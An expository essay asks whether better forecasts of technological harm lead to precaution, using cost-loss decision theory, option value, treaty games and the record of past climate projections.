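# Does Better Forecasting of Technological Harm Change What Societies Do?

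## What it means for a forecast to change what a society does

A forecast of technological harm is a prediction that a product or process will hurt people or their surroundings, or an estimate of how likely that is. The best-known examples concern global warming. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) found that climate models published from 1970 onward mostly projected later warming well. Emissions kept rising anyway. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a news report on the UN Environment Programme's latest emissions review, greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. They totalled 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, and the UN agency now calls a breach of the 1.5C warming limit inevitable after "decades of insufficient climate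 action". So a good forecast does not by itself bring a matching response. Whether a better one would have achieved more is harder to say, and the answer matters for decisions still to be made, such as how much to spend on forecasting the risks of artificial intelligence.

### Terms

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, such as "the river will flood the lower town on Thursday" or "there is a 30% chance that it will". A *projection* is a forecast conditional on assumed inputs, such as "if loggers clear the forest upstream, the river will flood the lower town about every third spring". It does not predict that the loggers will come. NCCS's *Projection* (2018), a Swiss government page, gives the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, in which a projection depends on assumptions that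 may or may not come true. A projection can therefore miss because the model of the river is wrong or because the loggers stay away. Once somebody labels a projection the most likely one, it becomes an ordinary forecast, according to the IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*.

*Accuracy* is how closely forecasts match what happens. If a river crests at 4.3 meters, a forecast of 4.2 was more accurate than a forecast of 5. *Precision* is how narrow a forecast is. "Between 4.1 and 4.3 meters" is more precise than "high water", but either can be wrong. Experts often avoid precision. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in June 2026 that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he added that high-status forecasters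 have little reason to give a number because they could lose status if it proves wrong.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about three times in ten. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks *resolution*, the ability to tell days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely. Tetlock holds that good forecasting requires both calibration and resolution.

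*Skill* is accuracy compared with that of a simple baseline, such as "no change". *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain online, has an invented year of daily rain forecasts that shows why the comparison matters. The forecasts are right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. But it rains on only 105 days of that year, so a forecaster who said "no rain" every morning would have been right on 260. A *skill score* expresses the gain over the baseline as a share of the gain that was possible:

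skill = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score) = (304 − 260) / (365 − 260) ≈ 0.42

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0.

*Lead time* is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns. A warning on Tuesday of a flood on Thursday has a lead time of two days. A *precaution* is a costly measure that someone takes before a harm occurs in order to prevent or reduce it, such as raising an embankment the summer before a flood. Because the measure must be costly, a council that responds to a flood warning by setting up a committee to discuss it has not yet taken a precaution. *Forecast quality* covers how accurate, precise, early and specific a forecast is. These qualities can conflict, since a flood forecast made a week ahead is usually less accurate than one made the day before.

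### The steps from forecast to precaution

A forecast leads to a precaution only if it reaches someone with the authority to act and that person believes it. The person must also gain by acting, or at least not lose by it. A measure that would reduce the harm must exist, and someone must carry it out.

Suppose a metal-plating works keeps acid in an old tank above a river that supplies a town's drinking water. An engineer calculates a 30% chance that the tank will burst within the year. Her forecast could fail to get the tank replaced in several ways. The purchasing office might file it without showing it to the manager who could order a new tank. The manager might see it but not believe it, because the previous engineer predicted a burst every spring. He might believe it but have little reason to act, because his bonus depends on this year's output and the town would suffer the consequences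 of a spill. He might want a new tank but find that no supplier can deliver one in under eighteen months. Or the tank might arrive and the fitters might leave it in the yard. In each case, the acid would stay in the old tank even if the engineer spent another month refining her estimate to 34%.

The chance of a precaution is the product of the chances that each of the six steps holds, given that the earlier ones have held. If five steps each have a chance of 0.8 and the remaining step, that the manager gains from acting, has a chance of 0.1, the chance of a precaution is about 3%. Guaranteeing a sound forecast, which raises the first step from 0.8 to 1, increases that to about 4%. Raising the chance that the manager gains from 0.1 to 0.5 instead increases it to about 16%. If any step has no chance of holding, there will be no precaution, however good the forecast is.

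The steps affect one another. An engineer with a long record of being right is easier to believe, so accuracy can sometimes overcome disbelief. A forecast made a year earlier would have given the supplier time to deliver, but that is a reason to want earlier forecasts, hardly more accurate ones. A more exact figure cannot, on its own, give the manager a stake in the town's water.

People who work on disaster warnings think in similar chains. *Early warning system* (2017), the UN disaster risk office's definition, lists four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication by an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one fails, the whole system may fail. Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues (2023), in *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain*, call the best possible hazard forecast "essentially useless" when communication between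 any two links breaks down. Golding, Ebert and colleagues (2023) report that forecasters generally foresaw the extreme weather disasters of 2021, and attribute the loss of life among vulnerable groups to poor preparation, failed communication or both. In Luxembourg, where several early signs preceded the floods of July 2021, Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2025) found that preset alert levels, procedures and the division of responsibilities limited what officials did with uncertain forecasts. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* concludes that even robust early warning systems for war rarely bring timely political action and seldom come with preventive measures ready to use.

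The UN's four elements rest on the assumption that whoever receives the warning would like to avoid the harm, so they leave out incentives such as the manager's bonus. The assumption is fair for storms, since hardly anybody earns a living from them. But a technological harm is usually a by-product of something that somebody sells, and the people best placed to stop it would often lose by doing so.

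### Why the effect of a forecast is hard to see

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. Growth in global emissions has roughly halved since 2016, and climate projections, cheaper technology and slower economic growth may each explain part of the slowdown. Nobody can tell from the emissions total alone how much each contributed. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, measures success in disaster work by the harm avoided, as when 4,000 people die where 100,000 might have. This is the right standard, but it is awkward to apply because officials have to estimate how many people would otherwise have died.

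A forecast that changes what people do may turn out false as a result. Such a forecast is called *self-defeating*. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses the standard example, which the philosopher Roger Buck gave in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and switch to other crops that the glut never comes. On Buck's account, calling the forecast self-defeating requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the economist kept it private. People must also have believed the forecast and acted on it. Harel likewise focuses on how people react to what they believe. He rejects, as too loose for his purpose, a popular definition that requires only that the way a forecast was spread helped make it true or false. Publicity can change events even if nobody believes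 the forecast. If a government acted on warming because a conference on the subject drew crowds, and no minister had taken in any of the projected temperatures, it would be a mistake to credit the projections.

A table of scores counts the economist's forecast as an error, and this way of scoring distorts any record of forecasts of harm. If governments receive ten equally good warnings of ten disasters, and heed five and so prevent five, the heeded warnings are recorded as false alarms and the other five as accurate. A historian who later collects the accurate warnings will find that governments ignored every one of them. The year 2000 computer bug is ambiguous in the same way, because either successful repairs or an exaggerated danger could explain the quiet New Year.

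Projections largely avoid this problem because they are conditional on given inputs. Had governments cut emissions sharply in the 1980s, a projection based on high emissions would not have matched what happened, but scientists could still have tested its physics using the emissions that did occur. The way forecasts are scored therefore can't be the only explanation for the slow response to climate projections.

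Selective memory also distorts the record of past warnings. After a disaster, journalists and inquiries search the files and find the memo that predicted it. They have no reason to look for equally confident memos that wrongly predicted disasters elsewhere, and nobody opens an inquiry when an embankment holds back a flood. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes how the political scientist Christoph Meyer began his research on warnings of war with the frequent claim, made about the Rwandan genocide among other cases, that leaders had excellent warnings and disregarded them. He asked whether the literature overrates the warnings and underrates how hard it was to know whom to believe, and concluded that the usual accounts put too much blame on leaders' unwillingness to listen. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco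 and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which officials may not notice, may not believe, or may believe but not act on.

An earlier paper, *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), by Meyer, de Franco and colleagues, also argues that critics who condemn a failure to prevent something often judge with hindsight and forget what else the same money and attention could have been used for. This work concerns wars, where a warning often depends on the judgment of a diplomat, an analyst or a reporter. It may apply poorly to fields in which forecasters have models and a record that anyone can check.

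It is difficult to find out afterward where a warning chain broke. Hoffmann and colleagues, who collect case histories of severe weather, report that forecasts and satellite images are often easy to obtain, but that exchanges between forecasters and the people who issued or received the warnings rarely leave a written record. Alerts sent to phones vanish within days. Historians therefore know most about the forecaster's step, which may be one reason accounts of failure focus on the forecast.

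### Having a forecast and improving it

People arguing about ignored forecasts often conflate three questions. The first is whether forecasts mattered at all, which requires a comparison with a society that had no forecast. The second is whether better forecasts would have mattered more, which requires a comparison with the same society holding a more accurate, earlier or more precise forecast. The third is whether inaccuracy was the main obstacle to precaution, which depends on whether the same money and effort would have produced more precaution at some other step.

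The value of improving a forecast depends on whether the improvement moves the estimate across the point at which somebody would decide differently. If the manager of the plating works were conscientious and replaced any tank with more than a 10% chance of bursting, the engineer's estimate of 30% would lead him to replace a tank that nobody had known was weak, and might save the town's water supply. Improving the estimate to 34% would add nothing, because he would order the new tank either way. But if the engineer had started with a careless estimate of 9%, correcting it to 30% would be as valuable as having a forecast where there had been none.

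Meteorologists have long understood that a forecast has value only if it influences what its users decide. "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value", wrote Allan Murphy, a pioneer in the evaluation of weather forecasts, in a line quoted in *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014). *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches the outcome, from its value, which is how much it benefits its users. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but almost no value. It also gives an example of the reverse. If a computer model predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong villages, it does badly on most standard measures, but a forecaster can still use it to warn the region. Murphy also noted that value does not rise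 linearly with quality. If quality is reduced to a single number, a forecast with a better score may even be less useful to its users.

Weather warnings have been useful, and more accurate ones more so, but accuracy has not been the only limit on their value. Estimates repeatedly put that value at about a tenth of what it could be, according to Golding (2019), in *What Makes Warnings Work*. Weather services traditionally blamed the shortfall on accuracy and worked hard to improve it, with what Golding calls spectacular results and very real benefits. Researchers have only more recently begun to study why people do not respond to accurate warnings, and the reasons include language and trust.

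Climate projections have been good and emissions have risen, but this record alone leaves all three questions open. The record would look the same if the projections had done nothing, or if emissions would have grown much faster without them but even more accurate projections would have added nothing.

Decision theory can establish when a better forecast ought to change a choice, but not what officials actually do. Histories of climate policy and other technological harms can locate the step at which a warning stopped, though nobody can rerun a history without its forecast. Comparisons of people with and without a weather or famine forecast can measure what it changed, but storms and droughts recur in a way that the harms of a new technology do not. Experiments can vary one feature of a forecast at a time, although their participants risk little. The record of AI forecasts can show who has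 acted on them so far, but it is too early to know whether the events in the gravest forecasts will happen.

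## When better information should change a decision, in theory

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a company owns many old acid tanks like the one at the plating works. Relining a tank costs C and rules out a burst this year. A burst does damage L. If the chance of a burst is p, leaving a tank alone costs pL on average, while relining it costs C whatever happens. Relining is cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when

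p > C/L

C/L is the break-even probability. If relining would prevent only part of the damage, L stands for that part. The conscientious manager who replaced any tank with more than a 10% chance of bursting was following this rule, assuming a burst costs ten times as much as a tank. Researchers have used yes-or-no decisions like this one to value weather forecasts since 1919, according to *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017).

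Let a burst cost $100,000 and relining $10,000. Counting in thousands, L = 100, C = 10 and the break-even probability is 0.1. Each tank has a 0.08 chance of bursting. With nothing more to go on, the company leaves all the tanks alone and loses 0.08 × 100 = 8 per tank on average. Then an engineer inspects them. In a fifth of the tanks she finds corrosion, and puts the chance of a burst at 0.32. For the rest she puts it at 0.02. Her figures still average 0.08, because looking at a tank does not strengthen it. But the company can now reline only the corroded ones, and its average cost per tank becomes

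0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 100 = 2 + 1.6 = 3.6

The inspection is therefore worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 per tank, and the company should pay up to that much for it. This is the *value of information*, the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. A perfect forecast would identify the eight tanks in a hundred that would burst and cut the cost to 0.8 per tank, so it would be worth 7.2. The engineer's forecast has about 61% of that value, even though 68 of every 100 tanks she condemns would have lasted the year.

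In general, the value of a forecast is

min(C, pL) − average of min(C, p′L)

where p is the probability before the forecast and p′ the probability after it. The first term is the cost of the best single policy for all the tanks, and the second is the cost of choosing separately for each.

The difference is zero when the forecast changes no decision. Suppose the tanks are in worse condition, and the inspection puts half of them at a risk of 0.4 and half at 0.2. Both figures exceed 0.1, so the company relines every tank at 10 each, as it would have done without the inspection, even if the engineer's estimates are perfectly calibrated. A perfect forecast would still cut the average cost to 3 per tank, but only by showing which tanks the company could safely leave alone. Once a danger justifies precaution, better forecasts can save money only by showing where less precaution is enough.

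Suppose that, with the original tanks, the company bears only a tenth of the damage and the town downstream bears the rest. The company's own L is then 10 and its break-even probability is 10/10 = 1, so even a perfect forecast would not make relining profitable. Leaving a corroded tank alone costs the company 3.2 in expected damage, while relining it costs 10, so the company does nothing. The inspection is therefore worthless to the company, and the company and the town together still lose 8 per tank.

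A liability law that made the company pay a third of the damage would change this. The company's expected loss on a corroded tank would rise to about 10.7, so it would reline the tank, and the company and the town together would gain the full 4.4. Without the inspection, the law would have no effect, because the company's expected loss on an average tank would be only 2.7, too little to justify relining it. The gain therefore requires both the law and the forecast and cannot be credited to either alone.

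The inspection has value only for owners whose relining cost is between 2 and 32. Whatever the inspection found, an owner who could reline for less than 2 would reline every tank, and one who had to pay more than 32 would reline none. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that a forecast is most valuable when C/L equals the ordinary frequency of the harm. In the example, this happens at a relining cost of 8, where the inspection would be worth 4.8. Better forecasts therefore matter most to people who are close to undecided, and a firm that earns a great deal from a hazardous product is usually far from undecided.

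All this assumes the owner does what the rule recommends. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that somebody acts on a warning. If the company's fitters reline only half the tanks the engineer condemns, the inspection is worth 2.2 instead of 4.4. The rule also minimizes an average, which suits an owner of many tanks better than a town that could not survive the loss of its only water supply. David Stephenson of the University of Exeter has derived how much total losses vary around their average in repeated decisions of this kind, which matters to anyone who could be ruined by one bad year.

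### Waiting to learn

The company could reline a tank this year or next, but many decisions about technology are harder to postpone or reverse. For those decisions, the prospect of a better forecast matters even before the forecast arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this problem in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and by the second period everyone will know how much the preserved land is worth.

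Suppose a dam in a valley would yield 60 in the second period, while the wild valley would yield either 90 or 10, with equal chances. A planner who looks only at averages compares 60 with 50 and builds. But a planner who waits can keep the valley if it turns out to yield 90 and build the dam if it would yield only 10, for an average of (90 + 60)/2 = 75. Waiting is therefore worth 75 − 60 = 15. The planner should build now only if the dam would yield over 15 more than the wild valley in the first period.

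Economists call this gain *option value*, or *quasi-option value*. In general, it is the average payoff from making the best choice after learning, minus the payoff from making the best choice based on averages. It can't be negative, since a planner who waits can always ignore what she has learned and build the dam anyway. It doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher calls it a conditional value of information, because the information has value only to someone who has not yet built the dam.

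This reasoning can favor taking a precaution, which is how people often use it, or delaying one. Fisher shows that the same mathematics describes a firm deciding when to build a factory. If the precaution is itself a permanent investment, such as equipment that has no other use, option value is a reason to delay it. The OECD's example is fishing boats, which owners cannot easily convert to other work. Which kind of irreversibility matters more depends on the numbers. For climate, *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* found that environmental irreversibility usually outweighed the irreversibility of investment, with an option value of about half the opportunity cost.

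What people do now also affects how well off they will be later, which complicates the decision further. In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general condition for when the prospect of learning should reduce a risky activity today, but for pollutants that accumulate, the condition often doesn't determine the answer. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models that case with two periods and a useful product that may turn out to be toxic. Part of what people consume in the first period stays in the environment and adds to any damage in the second. Between the two periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the product is.

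Expecting to learn more later has two opposing effects on precaution now. Society will be able to adjust its later consumption to what scientists find, which makes it better off on average and so gives it less reason to take precautions now. But because later consumption will depend on the findings, and will be high if they are reassuring, the future is more uncertain before they arrive. People who save more when their future becomes riskier, a tendency economists call *prudence*, will want to consume less of the product today. Economists measure prudence by −v‴/v″ and risk aversion by −v″/v′, where v is the utility people get from consumption. In the cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, better expected information justifies more precaution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

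With the utility functions that economists use most, whether the prospect of learning more should reduce consumption now depends on whether relative risk aversion is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of it ranging from 0.1 to 100. In their numerical example with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of a signal that would move the odds from 50–50 to 70–30 cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when they added the rule that nobody could remove the pollutant later. At exactly 1, the prospect of learning had no effect until that rule began to bind. At 2, and without the rule, the prospect of learning raised consumption. Many climate-economy models of the 1990s assumed a value of exactly 1, and Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning hardly mattered in those models.

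The prospect of learning more does not by itself justify either waiting for better science or acting because the science is uncertain. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) set out conditions under which the precautionary principle makes economic sense, and explain why precautionary policies are still unlikely to emerge for a global pollution problem. Their later encyclopedia entry, *Option Value and Precaution*, concludes that the argument from irreversibility has "a weak economic basis" because other effects interfere. That seems right as a general conclusion, but the argument can still be strong for a particular harm if the damage is permanent and the precaution is easy to undo.

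### Near and distant forecasts

Most forecasters update their forecasts over time. A relief organization following a hurricane, for example, gets a new forecast every day, each more accurate than the last about where the storm will be on Friday. It can make rough plans on Sunday and correct them on Tuesday, at some cost. Millner and Heyen modeled this situation to find the lead times at which accuracy is most valuable.

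In every period, a decision-maker chooses a position, such as where to station relief supplies. She loses an amount proportional to the square of its distance from the position that would have been best, plus α/2 times the square of the distance she moves. One large move therefore adds more to her loss than several small ones covering the same distance, which is why it helps to see ahead. Each period she also receives new forecasts for every future period, with precision that depends on how far ahead that period is.

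When moving is cheap, the value of a little extra precision falls steadily as lead time grows. When moving is expensive and the decision-maker is patient, it rises at first and then falls, often with a peak only a few periods ahead. For weak forecasts, and uncertainty that is equally large at every distance, Millner and Heyen's formula for the value of precision m periods ahead, relative to one period ahead, is

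βᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − (a²β)ᵐ) / (1 − a²β)

Here β is the weight given to the next period's results compared with this period's, and a is the weight that the best plan gives to staying put. With β = 0.9 and α = 2, a is about 0.52. Compared with precision one period ahead, precision two periods ahead is worth 12% more, but precision ten periods ahead is worth only about half as much. And α = 2 already describes a rather inflexible person, who follows less than a fifth of the variation in her surroundings. Allowing for overlap between forecasts strengthens the result, since a good forecast for tomorrow partly replaces one made last week.

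Hurricane forecasts improved at all lead times between 1970 and 2015, and most at the longest. Yet for moderately flexible users, much of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short lead times. Improvements beyond 48 hours played a significant part only for very inflexible users, and even for them, improvements beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of the gain. Millner and Heyen repeat a story of Arrow's from his time as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning purposes.

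Whether this carries over to technological harm depends on how quickly people can respond. In the model, an adjustment may be expensive, but it takes effect at once. If no supplier can deliver a new tank in under eighteen months, a forecast made a year ahead is too late, however accurate. The model also leaves out disasters that close off later choices, and in it a given error causes the same loss in good times and bad. Millner and Heyen say that it suits a town or firm adapting to a changing climate, but not the world's decision about how much to emit, because global emissions alter the climate being forecast.

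### What a planner would pay to know

For that larger decision, economists usually imagine a single planner who sets emissions for the world. *The value of climate change research* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015) describes an estimate by the school's economist Chris Hope of the value of better knowledge of the transient climate response. The transient climate response is the warming after 70 years in which the concentration of carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and its traditional range was 1 to 2.8°C. Using an economic model of climate damage, Hope calculated that halving this uncertainty would be worth $10.3 trillion in present value if it happened in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it happened in time to adjust them by 2030.

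The tank inspection was worth 4.4 because the company relined the corroded tanks, and Hope's estimate of trillions of dollars depends on the same kind of response. Hope writes that governments must "re-optimize emissions" when the information arrives, but adds that better information may still have value when people and governments do not act optimally. If each government followed a fixed energy policy regardless of what scientists reported, halving the uncertainty would be worth nothing. If there were a 3% chance that governments would adjust fully, as in the plating works example, it would be worth about $300 billion.

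Responding to only some of the information could be worse than ignoring all of it. Governments that already emit more than they should might relax after reassuring news but not act on alarming news. Better information could then raise emissions and leave the world worse off. A model in which a planner makes the decisions can't show this risk, because the planner would never make that mistake.

Other valuations rest on similar assumptions. Cooke et al. (2015) valued a more accurate satellite system that could establish the rate of warming from fewer years of measurements. They assumed that a high rate would trigger a shift to a suitable climate policy, and that a low rate would spare the world unnecessary expense. Governments would have to agree on the rate that triggers the shift. The value of information also depends on how quickly it arrives. In *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate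 sensitivity uncertainty*, perfect information has value from the start of the century, whereas the value of gradual learning becomes apparent only in the second half.

Figures like this do influence budgets. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge academic helps to improve climate modelling* reports that the business case for a £97 million Met Office supercomputer included another of Hope's studies, which valued better information about a key component of climate sensitivity at about $590 billion, roughly a seventeenth of the other estimate. The gap, whatever its cause, is a reason not to treat either figure as a price.

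### When there are many deciders

No planner sets global emissions. Each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each would prefer that others make them. Information can hurt when there are several decision-makers, though it can't hurt a single one who is free to ignore it.

The economists Na and Shin showed this in 1998 for a treaty among three countries. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, explain and extend their model. Suppose that every unit of cleanup, whoever does it, is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the last, and that y units cost the country doing them y²/2. A country on its own cleans up until one more unit would cost more than it gains for itself. Members of a treaty count one another's gains as well, so in a treaty of all three each does six units. The payoffs are these:

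| Country's gain per unit | All three in the treaty | This country stays out, the other two cooperate | No treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

A treaty of all three countries is best for the group, with a total of 54 against 29 for no treaty. But the country that gains least would leave, since it gets 10.5 outside the treaty and nothing inside it. The other two would not keep the treaty without it, because the middle country would get 9.5 in a treaty of two and 10 with no treaty.

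Now suppose that nobody knows which country will gain how much. Each expects to gain 2 per unit, so it expects 18 whether it is inside the treaty or outside. In the model, an indifferent country joins, so the treaty of all three survives. A forecast that revealed each country's exact gain would cut the total from 54 to 29. With more than three countries, the effect is smaller but in the same direction. Finus and Pintassilgo find that three countries cooperate when they join without knowing their own gains, but that only the two with the most to gain cooperate when they know.

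The result depends heavily on what the countries learn. Finus and Pintassilgo show that it reverses if the countries are uncertain about the size of the common benefit rather than about who gets it. Three countries then cooperate whether or not they learn, and learning helps them choose the right amount of cleanup. The result also reverses if the winners can pay the losers and there are at least ten countries, because cooperation among unlike countries offers larger savings to share. Even with three countries, payments would undo the harm done by learning. The country that gains most could pay the one that gains least between 10.5 and 13.5 to stay in, and neither would be worse off than if it left.

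Charles Kolstad's *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2003) looks more closely at uncertainty that all countries share. In its model, a country gains 1 by polluting, and its pollution harms every country, itself included, by a fraction γ of that gain. A treaty is worth keeping only if its members' combined gain from one country's restraint, γ times their number, exceeds 1. If a treaty has more members than it needs, any one of them can leave while the others keep restraining their pollution. The stable size is therefore the smallest whole number above 1/γ. It is seven when γ is 0.16 and three when γ is 0.45, so a worse problem produces a smaller treaty, though one that does more good.

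Suppose those two values are equally likely. If countries learn which value is correct before they join, the treaty has three or seven members, five on average. If they never find out, it has four. If they find out after joining but before deciding how much to emit, it has three. But if the chance of the higher value is one in ten, a treaty of seven can also hold when countries learn after joining, compared with six when they never learn. Kolstad concludes that learning can enlarge or shrink a treaty, depending on the numbers.

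The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of international public health agreements, which found that countries cooperated only after they had largely resolved their uncertainty about what worked. Political scientists such as Oran Young have argued, by contrast, that nations agree more easily on fair terms before they know how those terms will affect them. President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, while the European Commission cited the risk of delay as a reason to act despite the uncertainty.

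The ignorance that helps in Na and Shin's model would also be hard to preserve. A low-lying island and a cold oil exporter have a fair idea of their interests without a precise forecast, and a country that joins and then finds that it loses out may withdraw. The difference between two members and three is also small compared with the number of countries that stay out either way. Free-riding limits membership in these treaties far more than any forecast could. Games in which harm begins abruptly at a threshold work differently, and researchers have tested those in laboratories.

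### Measures that hold up in many futures

If forecasts are poor, or people cannot agree on which to believe, it may be better to look for measures that work tolerably whatever happens. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Analysts test a proposed measure in many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. At a summit in 2008, climate modelers argued that adapting to climate change required more accurate predictions of regional weather and climate extremes than their models could yet give. Suraje Dessai, Lempert and colleagues argued in 2009 that the limits of climate prediction need not limit adaptation.

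Suppose a town sits beside a river that may rise a little or a lot, and nobody trusts the estimated odds. A low wall costs 10 but fails in a large rise, causing damage of 90. A high wall costs 40 and holds in both cases. A low wall on wide foundations costs 15, and the town can raise it later for another 35. *Regret* is how much more the town pays in total than it would have paid with the best measure for the rise that occurs.

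| Measure | Total cost, small rise | Total cost, large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| High wall | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 15 | 50 | 10 |

The wall on wide foundations costs only a little more than the cheapest choice in either future, and the town can choose it without estimating how likely a large rise is.

The town still relied on a forecast when it chose which two futures to put in the table. A third could be added, in which a very large rise overtops every wall and does damage of 200. Moving the houses would cost 60 in any future. That looked extravagant before, with a largest regret of 50, but every wall now has a largest regret of at least 150, so moving becomes the robust choice. The third future belongs in the table only if the river could plausibly rise that far, which hydrologists would have to judge. The wall on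 wide foundations also needs a later forecast, early enough for the builders to raise the wall before the water comes.

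## How accurate the early climate projections were

In 1972, John Sawyer of Britain's Met Office projected that the world would warm by 0.6°C between 1969 and 2000. It warmed by 0.51 to 0.56°C. Scientists then thought that the world had been cooling for decades, so Sawyer had to foresee a change of direction as well as its size. He also assumed that the air would hold 375 to 400 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in 2000. The true figure was 370, according to Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*

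Like any projection, Sawyer's depended on its assumed inputs as well as its physics, so a fair test has to score the two separately.

### Separating the physics from the emissions

A *radiative forcing* is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth takes in from the sun and the energy it gives off to space, measured in watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7. Methane and other greenhouse gases add to the total, while fine particles in smoke and haze mostly reduce it.

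Hausfather and colleagues scored each old projection in two ways. They compared the projected temperature trend with the measured one, and they compared how much warming the model and the real world produced for a given forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The implied response is an estimate of the transient climate response, the quantity whose uncertainty Hope valued in trillions of dollars. It is calculated by dividing warming by the increase in forcing, then multiplying by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of CO2. Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.2 watts per square metre. Its implied response is 1.85°C. If people emit less than the model assumed, so that forcing grows by only 0.8 watts per square metre and the world warms by 0.4°C, the real implied response is also 1.85°C. The model projected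 50% too much warming because it assumed too much forcing, but it was right about how much warming a given increase in forcing would cause.

Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected future temperatures and gave the carbon dioxide levels those projections were based on. They found 14 projections in 11 papers, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They also examined the 2007 IPCC report but left it out of the main count, because ten years of later data were too few to judge it. They tested each projection from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

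Ten of the 17 projections matched observations on temperature alone. Of the others, four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen matched on implied response, which measures warming relative to the change in forcing. One of the three that failed this test was a 1971 model by Rasool and Schneider, whose response was far too weak. Schneider identified the problem within four years, and his 1981 projection with Thompson had a skill score of 0.76, compared with 0.19 for the 1971 projection.

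Allowing for forcing raised the number of passes from 10 to 14 but did not raise the average skill score, which was 0.69 on both measures against a baseline of "no change". Some of the extra passes may reflect wider margins of error, since nobody knows the actual forcing precisely. The skill scores are therefore better evidence than the rise in passes.

A forecast of no change in temperature was a reasonable baseline in 1972, but by 2001 anyone could have beaten it by extending the warming trend of the previous 25 years. The projections from the 1970s are therefore the most impressive, even though their models were the crudest.

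### Hansen's three scenarios

James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a US Senate hearing in June 1988 that he was 99% sure global warming had begun. *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) contains the projections he presented there, which came from running a global climate model under three scenarios. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, describes forcing as growing exponentially in Scenario A and roughly linearly in Scenario B. In Scenario C, forcing almost stopped growing after 2000.

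From 1984 to 2017, the world warmed by 0.19 or 0.21°C per decade, depending on the dataset. According to RealClimate, the model used by Hansen and colleagues had projected 0.33°C per decade in Scenario A, 0.28 in B and 0.16 in C. They had called B "perhaps the most plausible", but it projected about 40% more warming than occurred. Counting from 1988, Hausfather and colleagues estimated that B overstated the warming by 54%.

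Scenario B projected carbon dioxide almost exactly, at 401 ppm in 2016 compared with a measured 404. Its main errors were in other gases, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. As a result, forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Correcting for this lowers the projected warming from 0.28 to 0.22°C per decade, which is within the margin of error of the measurements. The projection was too warm partly because governments had acted to prevent a different harm, damage to the ozone layer.

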